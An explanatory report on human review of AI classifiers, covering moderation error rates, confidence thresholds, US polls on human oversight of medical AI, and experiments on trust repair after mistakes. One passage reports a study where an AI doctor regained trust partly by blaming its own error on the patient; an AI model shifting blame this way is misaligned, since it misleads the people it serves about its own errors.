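# Human review of AI decisions: what people ask for, and whether it restores trust in automated classifiers

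## What do trust, reliance and human review mean for an automated classifier?

An automated classifier is a computer system that sorts cases into categories. It labels a scan as tumour or no tumour, a loan applicant as a good or bad risk, or a social media post as harmful or harmless. Classifiers make mistakes, and many people say they would trust one only if a human checked its outputs or made the final decision. Human review means that a person looks at a classifier's output and can change it, either before it takes effect or afterwards on appeal. People may want human review without trusting the classifier more when they get it. Even if they do trust it more, the classifier and its reviewers may not deserve that trust, since a reviewer may miss most of the errors.

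### From a score to a decision

Content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules, is one example. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described a process with two stages (Meta, 2022). A model first predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech. Separate enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human review team.

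Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts, 50 of them harmful, and its classifier flags 60. Of those 60, 40 are harmful and 20 are false positives, harmless posts that the classifier flags as harmful. The 10 harmful posts it missed are false negatives. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is 97% (40 correct flags plus 930 harmless posts left alone), but a classifier that flagged nothing would score 95%. People whose posts are removed have more reason to care about precision, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* define as the percentage of removals that were correct. In this example, precision is only two thirds (40 of the 60 flagged posts).

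On a large platform, even a tiny error rate affects many people. Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content that quarter, but users had produced hundreds of billions of items, so there could have been hundreds of millions of mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the rate of mistakes held steady the following quarter, except that the number of false positives more than doubled. Some of these errors are human, because the count includes harmless posts that reviewers took down (Meta, *False Positive Volume*, 2025). Mistakes also affect prominent accounts. In autumn 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate, and the company blamed errors in its systems each time (Wallace, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, 2026).

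Most classifiers produce a probability, and engineers choose how high it must be for the system to act. According to Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*, lowering this confidence threshold catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. Engineers can also use a threshold to send doubtful cases to a person. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into human-written, AI-generated, and human-written but polished with AI. By default, the detector picks the most likely label, even when the top two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.80, it labelled 79% of the reviews automatically, at 94.7% accuracy, and left the other 21% for manual checking.

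Sending low-confidence cases to reviewers works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. *Sem-Detect* met that condition, with an average confidence of 0.91 on correct labels and 0.72 on incorrect ones. The condition can fail in moderation. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident on posts where human raters disagree more. The model may then be highly confident about satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, and a confidence threshold would keep those disputed posts away from reviewers.

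### Where a person can step in

In the most demanding form of human review, a person approves every output before it takes effect. This is one kind of human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person takes part in each decision. If that person also has the final say, the classifier only advises, and the person can decide against its advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, contrast this with a human supervisor, who watches a system make decisions and intervenes when something looks wrong.

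A big platform has too many posts for people to approve every decision. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which works out to about four million posts per reviewer each month.

Platforms therefore tend to send uncertain cases to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng describe the usual rule as a pair of thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper one, keeps posts that score below the lower one, and queues the rest for review. They object that fixed thresholds don't adjust to the number of reviewers working, so posts back up in the queue at busy times. For each post, their alternative weighs the harm a reviewer might prevent against the delay the post would add to the queue.

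Some systems use a single cut-off, and its position determines which mistakes no human sees. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two cases. For posts that users have reported, software removes those it confidently rates harmful and passes the rest to moderators, so no one reviews the wrongful automatic removals. For newly written posts, software skips those it confidently rates harmless, so no one reviews the harmful posts it misses.

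Designs of this sort usually assume that the reviewer is right. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) treats the person who receives the doubtful cases as an "oracle" whose decision is correct by definition. Lykouris and Weng make much the same assumption, which is open to dispute. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Meta said in November 2026 that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, while its own employees complained that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Whether reviewers improve on a classifier depends on how often each makes mistakes, and on which cases.

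Review on appeal happens after a decision has taken effect, and only if the decision subject (the person the decision is about) asks for it. An appeal counts as human review only if a person decides it. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI. The promise and the report may be compatible if users must go through automated steps before a person makes the final decision.

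In an audit, reviewers check a sample of a classifier's decisions. *QUEST* (2021), a study of Facebook's review queues, describes sending reviewers a sample of flagged content to validate the classifiers' accuracy. An audit can reveal that one flag in three is wrong and lead engineers to fix the model, but it doesn't directly help an author whose wrongly removed post was outside the sample.

### Whose trust?

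The decision subject has something at stake in a particular case and usually sees little of the system. The reviewer sees hundreds of outputs and can learn where the classifier tends to go wrong. Much of the public has neither experience and answers surveys as an onlooker. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, point out that a person who judges a system from first-hand use can reach a different view of it than someone who relies on a certification label. One party's judgement can also become a cue for the next, for example through a notice that "a human has checked this decision". Most people who read that notice will never see how the check was done.

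Experiments blur these roles. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to imagine being military operators or social media moderators while viewing 14 images classified by AI. The participants answered as reviewers, but they didn't have a queue of cases to work through, and none of their own posts were at stake.

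### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Schlicker and colleagues, drawing on research on organisations, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something that matters to oneself, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, a property of the system that people can overestimate or underestimate. Reliance is what people do with an output, whether they follow it, change it or refuse to use it.

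Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Freel and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and Spillner and colleagues used a longer set of five-point items. Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people follow the system. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the system's output. If people must first give their own answer, researchers can also compute a switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

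People's trust in a classifier doesn't always match their reliance on it. Suppose again that a classifier has flagged 60 posts, and a reviewer must confirm or reject each flag. She rates her trust in the classifier at 2 out of 5, then confirms all 60 flags, for an agreement rate of 100%. Perhaps she has a quota and only a few seconds per post. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Or she may have judged every post for herself and reached the same answers. Conversely, someone who trusts a system highly may do the task by hand because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

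When she confirmed the 20 false positives, she showed overreliance, which means accepting outputs that are wrong. Underreliance means rejecting or altering outputs that are right. A colleague who rates his trust at 4 but rejects 10 of the 40 correct flags has an underreliance rate of 25%, while hers is zero, although he reports more trust.

Spillner and colleagues tested how closely reported trust is related to reliance. In their experiment, 298 people predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. The correlation between participants' reported trust and how often they agreed with the advice was 0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported lower trust but did not rely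 on the advice any less. The stakes were imaginary, and the correlation may differ for paid moderators or doctors. But it is low enough that a trust score is a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

Part of the gap comes from the agreement rate itself. If a reviewer would have removed a harmless post anyway, and the classifier also flags it, she counts as overreliant in a simple tally of agreement, even though the classifier didn't change her decision. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded people's first judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Having that first judgement allows two stricter measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started with the right answer keep it when the AI's advice is wrong.

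None of these counts fits decision subjects well. Someone whose post is removed doesn't get to accept or reject the classifier's output, and can only appeal, put up with the decision or leave the platform. The evidence on subjects and onlookers therefore comes mostly from what they report.

Human review raises trust if people trust a classifier more with review than without it, and an experiment can show this by comparing two groups. Restoring trust means regaining trust that was lost after an error, so a researcher needs to measure trust before the error, after it, and again once review is in place. Freel and colleagues took a single rating after the last image. Their results compare people who saw a mistake with people who saw none, but don't show whether anyone's trust fell and then recovered.

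### "Trust, but verify"

People who want human review often quote a slogan from arms control, "Trust, but verify." It translates a Russian saying, *doveryay, no proveryay*, which rhymes in the original. The saying seems to be fairly recent. Vladimir Dal's large collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it. English-language writers often credit Lenin, but the wording does not appear in his works. In February 1938 *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, used "trust and verify" to describe how the party should manage its own officials. The American writer Suzanne Massie later taught the saying to President Ronald Reagan.

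Reagan used the proverb "trust, but verify" on 8 December 1987, when he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting," and the audience laughed, according to the Reagan Library's transcript, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

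"Trust but verify" can mean relying on the other side now while checking some of what it does, or withholding trust until it has passed a check. Reagan's remarks leaned towards the second meaning. The Los Angeles Times, in *The Reagan Message Aims at 2 Audiences*, noted that in nearly every public comment that week he mentioned his wariness of signing a treaty without sufficient verification.

The inspections combined checking with reliance. Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, explains in *The INF Treaty* that the Soviet side destroyed each missile in front of his inspectors, who signed the report only when completely satisfied. The agency sent 129 teams for this work between 1988 and 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the 13 years after the treaty took effect, each side could also make a limited number of short-notice visits to listed sites,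 and otherwise relied on the other to comply. At the missile plant in Votkinsk, inspectors stopped and measured every missile rail car on its way out, but could look inside a canister only eight times a year.

A platform that relies on a classifier's outputs immediately and checks some of them later is using audits or appeals. If it withholds trust until a check has been made, a person has to approve every output. A confidence threshold combines the two approaches, because the platform relies on high-confidence outputs immediately and waits for a person to review the rest.

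The slogan "trust but verify" hides this difference. Freel and colleagues used it to label participants' wish for oversight, but the person they quoted would "only trust this AI device if a human has the final say". That person refused to rely on the classifier alone. The condition also fits poorly with a definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. Someone who sets it may be willing to trust the reviewer, or the classifier and reviewer together, and a researcher cannot tell which from a single question about "trust in the AI".

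## How many people want a human to check AI decisions, and for which decisions?

Like that participant, most Americans want a person involved, at least when pollsters ask about medicine. The size of the majority depends on the decision and on how the question is worded.

About 95% of respondents to a US poll wanted a human to take part in reading medical scans, even if AI were proven more accurate. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers phoned 1,397 US adults between 19 and 23 March and asked them to suppose it "were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading scans. In that case, 81% would rely on a combination of information from the AI and a human, 14% solely on information from a human, and 3% solely on information from the AI, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

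Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, read this as a sign that people don't trust AI. He may be partly right. In the same poll, 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, and some of them probably didn't accept the premise about scans. But someone who accepts the premise and doesn't distrust the AI can still sensibly want a radiologist to read the scan too. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in 100 and a radiologist misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, and either of them can send a patient for more tests, together they miss about one tumour in 200, though they also raise more false alarms.

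### From translation to insurance claims

Quinnipiac asked about one task, while the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked about eight healthcare tasks. Pew's results distinguish between AI with a final human review, AI on its own, and no AI at all. Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and released the results in August and October. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 3,362 of them answered online and 126 by telephone, and the margin of error was 1.8 points.

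Translation for patients met the least resistance. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 52% would accept AI translation with human review, 26% would accept it without review, and 12% wanted no AI. Solid majorities also accepted AI for scheduling, and again the largest group wanted a human to do a final review. It is unclear what a final review of a booked appointment would involve. Some respondents may choose review by default because it sounds prudent, rather than because they have a particular error in mind.

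For analysing scans and explaining test results, about half or more accepted AI if a human reviewed its work. Resistance was strongest for insurance claims, where 46% wanted AI to have no part in the decision and 5% would let it decide alone. At most 49% could therefore have chosen AI with human review. The real figure is probably below 40%, because only 40% of white, 39% of Black and 45% of Hispanic adults accepted any role for AI in claims, with or without review. Among Asian adults, a much smaller group, 65% did. Few people wanted AI to make diagnoses on its own.

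In *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, Heath (2026) writes that patients are uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis and claims even with a human in the loop. That does not describe all patients, but it fits the 46% who want AI kept out of claims. They could have chosen AI with human review and did not, so an insurer that promised it would not be offering what they asked for.

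Yam and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to the stakes, but the stakes can't fully explain them. More people seem to accept reviewed AI for scans than for insurance claims, even though a misread scan can be fatal and a patient can often appeal a refused claim. Who runs the system may also matter. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies would handle AI in healthcare, compared with 25% for doctors. People who distrust an insurer have little reason to feel reassured by a reviewer it employs.

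There is little evidence on human review outside medicine. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but it did not ask about a version in which an officer approves each target, so it is unclear how many opponents would accept that. Neither Pew's questions on review nor Quinnipiac's covered removed posts or refused loans. All of these surveys sampled people in the United States, so they are a poor guide to opinion in countries with different health systems or more trusted institutions.

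### Income, age and experience with AI

Quinnipiac's answers on scans vary more by income than by party or sex:

| Household income | AI and human together | Human alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 72% | 20% | 3% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 88% | 10% | 1% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| Over $200,000 | 85% | 8% | 5% |

People in the poorest group were the least likely to want a human and AI together and the most likely to want a human alone. In the richer groups, fewer people wanted a human alone, mostly because more wanted the combination. Very few people in any group wanted AI alone. A survey that counted only the wish for human review would make poorer respondents look more relaxed about AI, when more of them reject it.

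Pew found a similar pattern. Among upper-income adults, 86% were open to AI handling prescription refills, with or without human review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Upper-income adults were also more likely to say they would be comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment (43% compared with 22%).

Age has a less consistent effect. Between 81% and 85% of every generation born since 1946 chose the combination for scans. The figure was 71% among people born from 1928 to 1945, but 12% of them gave no answer. In Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026) to the October report, 23% of adults under 30 said they would be comfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Among adults under 30, 45% now expect AI to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022. Even so, only 11% of Quinnipiac's youngest group wanted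 a human alone to read scans. Many young people seem to dislike medical AI but still prefer a supervised version of it to none, though the two surveys asked about different tasks.

Quinnipiac did not break down its scan question by AI use, so it doesn't show whether people who use AI a lot want less checking. The nearest evidence concerns trust and comfort. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026) reports that people more familiar with AI tools were more comfortable with them and trusted them more. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that 25% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

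Using AI may lead people to trust it, or people who already like AI may use it more. Trends over time weakly favour the second explanation. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while trust in AI's information hardly changed. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) describes a national poll by Ohio State University's medical centre in which openness to AI in one's own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%.

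### How the wording changes the answer

Surveys that ask slightly different questions get very different answers. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. In Pew's survey, 30% were comfortable with their doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 60% were uncomfortable. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in four people are comfortable with their doctor using AI.

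Gallup got the highest figure even though its question gave AI the larger role, with the AI making the decision. The most likely reason is that the question explicitly promised an override. Pew's question also mentions a doctor, but respondents have to guess whether the doctor checks the AI's output or just passes it on. The surveys had different samples and may have offered different answers, so this comparison isn't an experiment. A pollster could test the explanation by showing the sentence about an override to only a random half of one sample.

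The answer options in a survey can also affect its results. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports the same share of uncomfortable respondents as the 2026 survey. According to IT-Online, 39% of the 11,004 adults surveyed in 2023 said they would be comfortable, so comfort appears to have dropped by nine points. But 10% of the 2026 respondents said they were not sure, and the 2023 percentages add up to 99, which leaves almost no room for that answer. Some people who would have chosen "comfortable" in 2023 may now say they are not sure.

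Quinnipiac's result differs even more from one by the polling firm Verasight. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 62.9% of 1,000 adults surveyed in May 2026 said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. In Quinnipiac's poll, 14% insisted on a human alone. Some of the difference may be because changing a dose affects the patient more directly than reading a scan does. The question wording may also have contributed, because Quinnipiac told people to assume that the AI was more accurate and listed a combination of human and AI as an answer.

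"A combination" is an easy answer. Both alternatives contained the word "solely", which makes them sound extreme, and a respondent with no firm view can pick the middle option without giving anything up. It also covers anything from a radiologist who reads every scan to one who audits a small sample each month, and the question didn't specify whose reading counts when the radiologist and the AI disagree. Some of the 81% surely want a human to have the final say, but the poll doesn't show how many. Pew's option of a final human review comes closer to measuring that, and 52% chose it for translation.

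Quinnipiac also asked about human review without mentioning a fee, a wait or a shortage of radiologists. In practice, a second reading takes up a specialist's time, and a patient may wait longer for the result. Large platforms have even less capacity for human review, because posts vastly outnumber reviewers. A pollster could ask whether people would wait an extra week for a human to check their scan, or pay $50 for it, and vary the figures between respondents. Support would presumably fall as the wait or price increased, but these polls didn't measure how quickly.

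Most respondents were also imagining the situation. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that only 16% of Pew's sample said a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. People who have just watched a classifier make a mistake may ask for something more specific.

### Control, disclosure and human contact

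Several other survey results can be mistaken for evidence of demand for human review. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). One interviewee in the article, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator*. Whether someone fears runaway machines doesn't determine whether they want a human to check a classifier that sorts X-rays.

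Pew's August release dealt mainly with disclosure. In it, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when it uses AI in their care. Pew Research Center (2026) also asked about half the sample, 1,737 people, whether a provider or its office should tell them about AI use in six tasks. 81% said yes for analysing scans and for making a diagnosis, 80% for explaining lab results, 72% for taking notes during an appointment, 64% for ordering refills and 56% for scheduling. As with review, demand was higher when AI came closer to a medical decision. But a hospital could meet the demand for disclosure by posting a notice, without having anyone check the AI's output.

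In the same survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their healthcare, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Human review doesn't give patients that choice, because it happens after the classifier has run.

People may also want a human for the contact itself. In Pew's survey, 47% of respondents expected AI to make relationships between patients and doctors worse, and 10% expected it to improve them. In Verasight's poll, majorities wanted only human providers to give emotional support and decide whether a medicine is necessary. A reviewer could check the decision about a medicine, but emotional support isn't a classification to correct. Quinnipiac found that 80% of adults would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. Some of them may worry about unfair schedules, which a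 human could review, while others may simply want a boss they can talk to.

Human contact and human review can each occur without the other. A radiologist may review every scan without ever meeting the patients. A call-centre agent who explains why the system refused a claim, but has no power to change the decision, provides contact without review.

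## What do people ask for after they see a classifier make a mistake?

After seeing a classifier make a mistake, some people say they will trust it only if a human checks its outputs or has the final say. The best evidence comes from a study by Freel and colleagues, in which participants played military operators or social media moderators. Unlike most survey respondents, they had seen the classifier at work. The data show how one mistake affects trust, but not how many people want a human involved or whether adding one would restore trust.

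### One mistake in 14 images

Freel and colleagues randomly assigned participants to 16 groups of about 23 people. The groups differed in setting (military or social media), in the severity of the mistake, and in when it came (on the first image, on the last, at a random point, or never). To decide which mistakes counted as severe, the researchers had 117 other people rate 30 candidate images. Nobody saw more than one mistake, and every mistake was a false positive.

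For each image, participants said whether they agreed with the classifier's label, and then learned the right answer, so the mistake was hard to miss. At the end they rated 12 statements about the classifier, such as whether they could always rely on it. Average trust, on the scale from 1 to 5, came out like this:

| | Mistake on first image | Mistake on last image | Mistake at random point | No mistake |
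|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

The overall averages are 3.03 for severe mistakes and 3.27 for mild ones. Both seem to include people who saw no mistake, because the researchers assigned those people to a "severe" or "mild" condition too. Without them, the average after a severe mistake is about 2.92, and the gap between severe and mild mistakes grows from 0.24 to roughly 0.35 points. A mild mistake made almost no difference. The two groups that saw no mistake differ by 0.14 points, so gaps of that size may be due to chance.

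Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight. They also note that after a late mistake, the classifier has no further decisions through which to regain trust. A second rating a day later might help distinguish the two explanations, since the mistake would no longer be recent but participants would still have seen no correct decisions after it.

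The clearest differences were in the military setting. Participants who saw a severe mistake last rated their trust 0.91 points lower than those who saw a mild mistake last, and 0.74 points lower than those who saw a mild mistake first. Their trust was also 0.81 and 0.85 points lower than that of the two groups that saw no mistake. There was no significant difference between participants who saw a severe mistake last and those who saw one earlier. For military operators, the evidence that severity affects trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that timing does.

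In the social media setting, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.55 points compared with one no-mistake group and 0.28 points compared with the other, but neither difference was significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive more when the stakes are lower. That is plausible, but with about 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of half a point. The researchers also found no significant difference between the two settings in the combined effect of severity and timing (p = 0.58).

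### "Should always be checked"

After the ratings, participants answered two open questions: whether they would trust the device and why, and whether their impression of it had changed. Neither question mentioned human review, so the people who asked for it raised the idea themselves. Their answers are stronger evidence that they wanted review than if they had ticked a box in a poll, but participants who didn't mention it may still have wanted it.

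Freel and colleagues list the desire for human oversight as one of five themes in the answers. They found it in both settings, especially after severe mistakes, but they don't say how many people expressed it.

One participant wanted a human to have the final say. Another, who saw the classifier get the first image wrong and the rest right, thought the later correct answers meant nothing and said the classifier "should always be checked by humans for error". Both answers fit the stricter reading of "trust but verify", in which trust has to wait for the check. "Always" rules out auditing only a small sample or using a confidence threshold that lets the surest outputs through unseen. The first participant asked for human authority over the decision, while the second might be satisfied with a checker who reports errors and leaves someone else to act on them.

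Another participant also saw a mistake on the first image but drew the opposite conclusion. Once the classifier started getting everything right, the participant stopped seeing it as a bad tool and called it a "surprisingly really good AI tool". Good performance was enough for them, without adding a human.

The participants had already agreed or disagreed with every label, but their answers changed nothing. When they asked for a human to review the outputs, they may have wanted someone better qualified, or the power to overrule the classifier themselves. Someone whose own post has just been removed may care more about getting it back than about who checks future posts.

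No group in the experiment worked with a human reviewer, and everyone took part in a single session. The answers are therefore evidence of what people say they want after a mistake, but they don't show whether a reviewer would have raised the 2.72.

### Betting against the algorithm

Freel and colleagues recorded what people said about trust. Ten years earlier, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied what people did after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, with money at stake. The algorithms were statistical models that made numerical forecasts, not classifiers, but their users faced a similar problem.

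In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In an unpaid first round, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results. A second group made their own forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

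People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. This cost them money, since their own forecasts earned $1.38 on average and the model's would have earned $1.78. They were also less confident in the model (2.49 out of 5) than people who had seen no forecasts (3.04). People who had seen only their own mistakes were about as confident in themselves as people who had seen none.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when 1,036 people online ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The human forecasts had nearly twice the model's average error. The pattern also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement isn't the only cause. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and the model did better for 83% of them. As a group, these 741 people were still less likely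 to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

Inflated expectations may be part of the reason. In the airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right. But they also expected a human forecaster to get about 17 right, and the human got two. Seeing human mistakes still didn't make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

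These studies provide only limited evidence about human review. Participants had to choose between the model and a human, so nobody could ask for the model with a human checking it. Some who bet on their own forecasts might have been happy with that option. The model's forecasts of student success were also off by 23 percentiles on average, so participants saw repeated errors, whereas the classifier in Freel and colleagues' experiment was right at least 13 times out of 14.

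People don't seem to start out hostile to algorithms. Before they saw any forecasts, participants in the admissions study had more confidence in the model than in themselves. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) found that 189 people initially favoured algorithmic financial advisers over human ones. In its second experiment, with 294 people, a single piece of wrong advice substantially lowered trust. The system's name also affects trust. In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, trust after an error in an investment task averaged 67.07 when the system was called "AI" and 62.65 when it was called an "algorithm". Results from 2015 about a "statistical model" may therefore overstate how harshly people judge an AI classifier today.

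Dietvorst and colleagues admit they have "little to say" about how to win back people who have seen an algorithm err. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), tested letting people modify the algorithm's forecasts.

### How to test whether review restores trust

In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) measured trust before a failure, just after it, and again after a remedy. All three measurements are needed to test whether trust is restored, but the remedy they tested was a message from the AI, not human review. They count any rise above the level just after the failure as repair, and a return to the level before the failure as complete repair.

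The study's 512 participants initially rated their trust in an AI doctor at 5.35 out of 7. After they read a dialogue in which it gave dubious advice about fish oil, their trust fell to 3.19. When the AI doctor explained the error, trust rose to 3.88, about a third of the way back. Trust recovered most, to 4.38, when the AI doctor had a human-like appearance, expressed sympathy, and blamed the error on the patient for supplying too little information, so an AI system can evidently regain trust without doing anything to deserve it.

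Every participant in that experiment read some kind of repair message, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without one. Studies of robots suggest it could be a lot. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), an experiment with 38 people, trust fell after the robot broke it, then partly recovered, to 6.21, even in the group that got no explanation. It reached 7.89 in the group that got one. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helps people bathe dipped when the robot began making errors, then returned almost to its starting level although the errors continued. If a platform added human review after an error and trust rose, some of the rise might have happened anyway.

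Estimates of how much trust is restored can also depend on which earlier rating is used as the baseline. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a delivery robot was 65.3 before people worked with it, 76.5 after it succeeded, 57.0 after it failed, and 65.6 after it apologised. The apology repaired 44% of the loss if the baseline is the rating after the success, and all of it if the baseline is the first rating.

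A direct test for content moderation could have participants write posts, watch a classifier sort them correctly for a while, and rate their trust in it. The classifier would then remove a harmless post, and participants would rate their trust again. Next, the researcher would tell a random half that a person will now check every removal before it takes effect, and tell the other half nothing. Both halves would then watch the same further decisions and rate their trust a third time.

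Suppose trust falls from 3.4 to 2.7 in both halves, then rises to 3.2 with review and 3.0 without. The effect of review is the difference between the two recoveries:

(3.2 − 2.7) − (3.0 − 2.7) = 0.2

Trust rose by 0.5 points in the group with review, but 0.3 points of that would have returned without review. Review therefore restored 0.2 of the 0.7 points lost, a little under 30%.

Two more groups who never see a mistake, only one of which is told about a reviewer, would show whether human review restores lost trust. If announcing a reviewer also adds 0.2 points for people who have lost no trust, then review raises trust generally, not just after an error. The researcher should also ask separately about the classifier, the reviewer and the two together, because participants may trust the new arrangement more without trusting the classifier more.

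In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had seen the model perform were less willing to bet on it, and their lower confidence in it explained only part of this. A test of whether trust is restored should therefore combine ratings with a choice that has consequences, such as whether to keep posting under the classifier or pay a small fee to avoid it.

Researchers could also learn from a second mistake that the reviewer misses. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people's trust after a robot failed depended on the severity of both that failure and the previous one. Trust that looks restored may be lost more easily after another mistake.

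Such a test would need about 165 people per group, about seven times as many as Freel and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points in the final ratings. This assumes that ratings would vary as much as they did in their experiment.

### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have run this test with human review as the remedy. The closest ones each lack something important.

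In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2021), 252 people watched short videos of a simulated robot making mistakes, such as reaching for the wrong object. Participants typed a warning, saw the robot correct itself, and rated their trust before and after. Average trust rose from between 1.3 and 1.6 out of 5 to about 4.2. However, the study had no comparison group, and a tutorial had suggested to participants when to choose "distrust". The videos also showed only successful corrections, whereas the system avoided failure 67% of the time when the researchers tested it, so participants' trust probably rose higher than it should have.

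In that study, the participants caught the error themselves. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, came closer to testing review by another person. They had 236 people ask a shopping chatbot about a rice cooker. The chatbot followed a script containing either two or six false statements, such as a capacity of 16 litres instead of 1.6. A random half of the participants then received a message from a human agent, who apologised and corrected the facts.

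The more false statements the chatbot made, the lower people rated its service, but ratings fell less when a human agent corrected it. In a second experiment with 364 people, the correction reduced participants' frustration but did little for their discomfort at finding that a chatbot they had expected to be reliable was wrong. Perhaps people were glad to get the right answer but still thought the chatbot unreliable. The researchers measured service quality, not trust, and only once, after the correction, so they can't show how much trust anyone lost or regained.

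Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, reversed the roles and had an AI correct a human. They had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. For some participants, the adviser missed an invalid choice. Depending on the group, the adviser found the error later in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or worked under an AI that flagged errors automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

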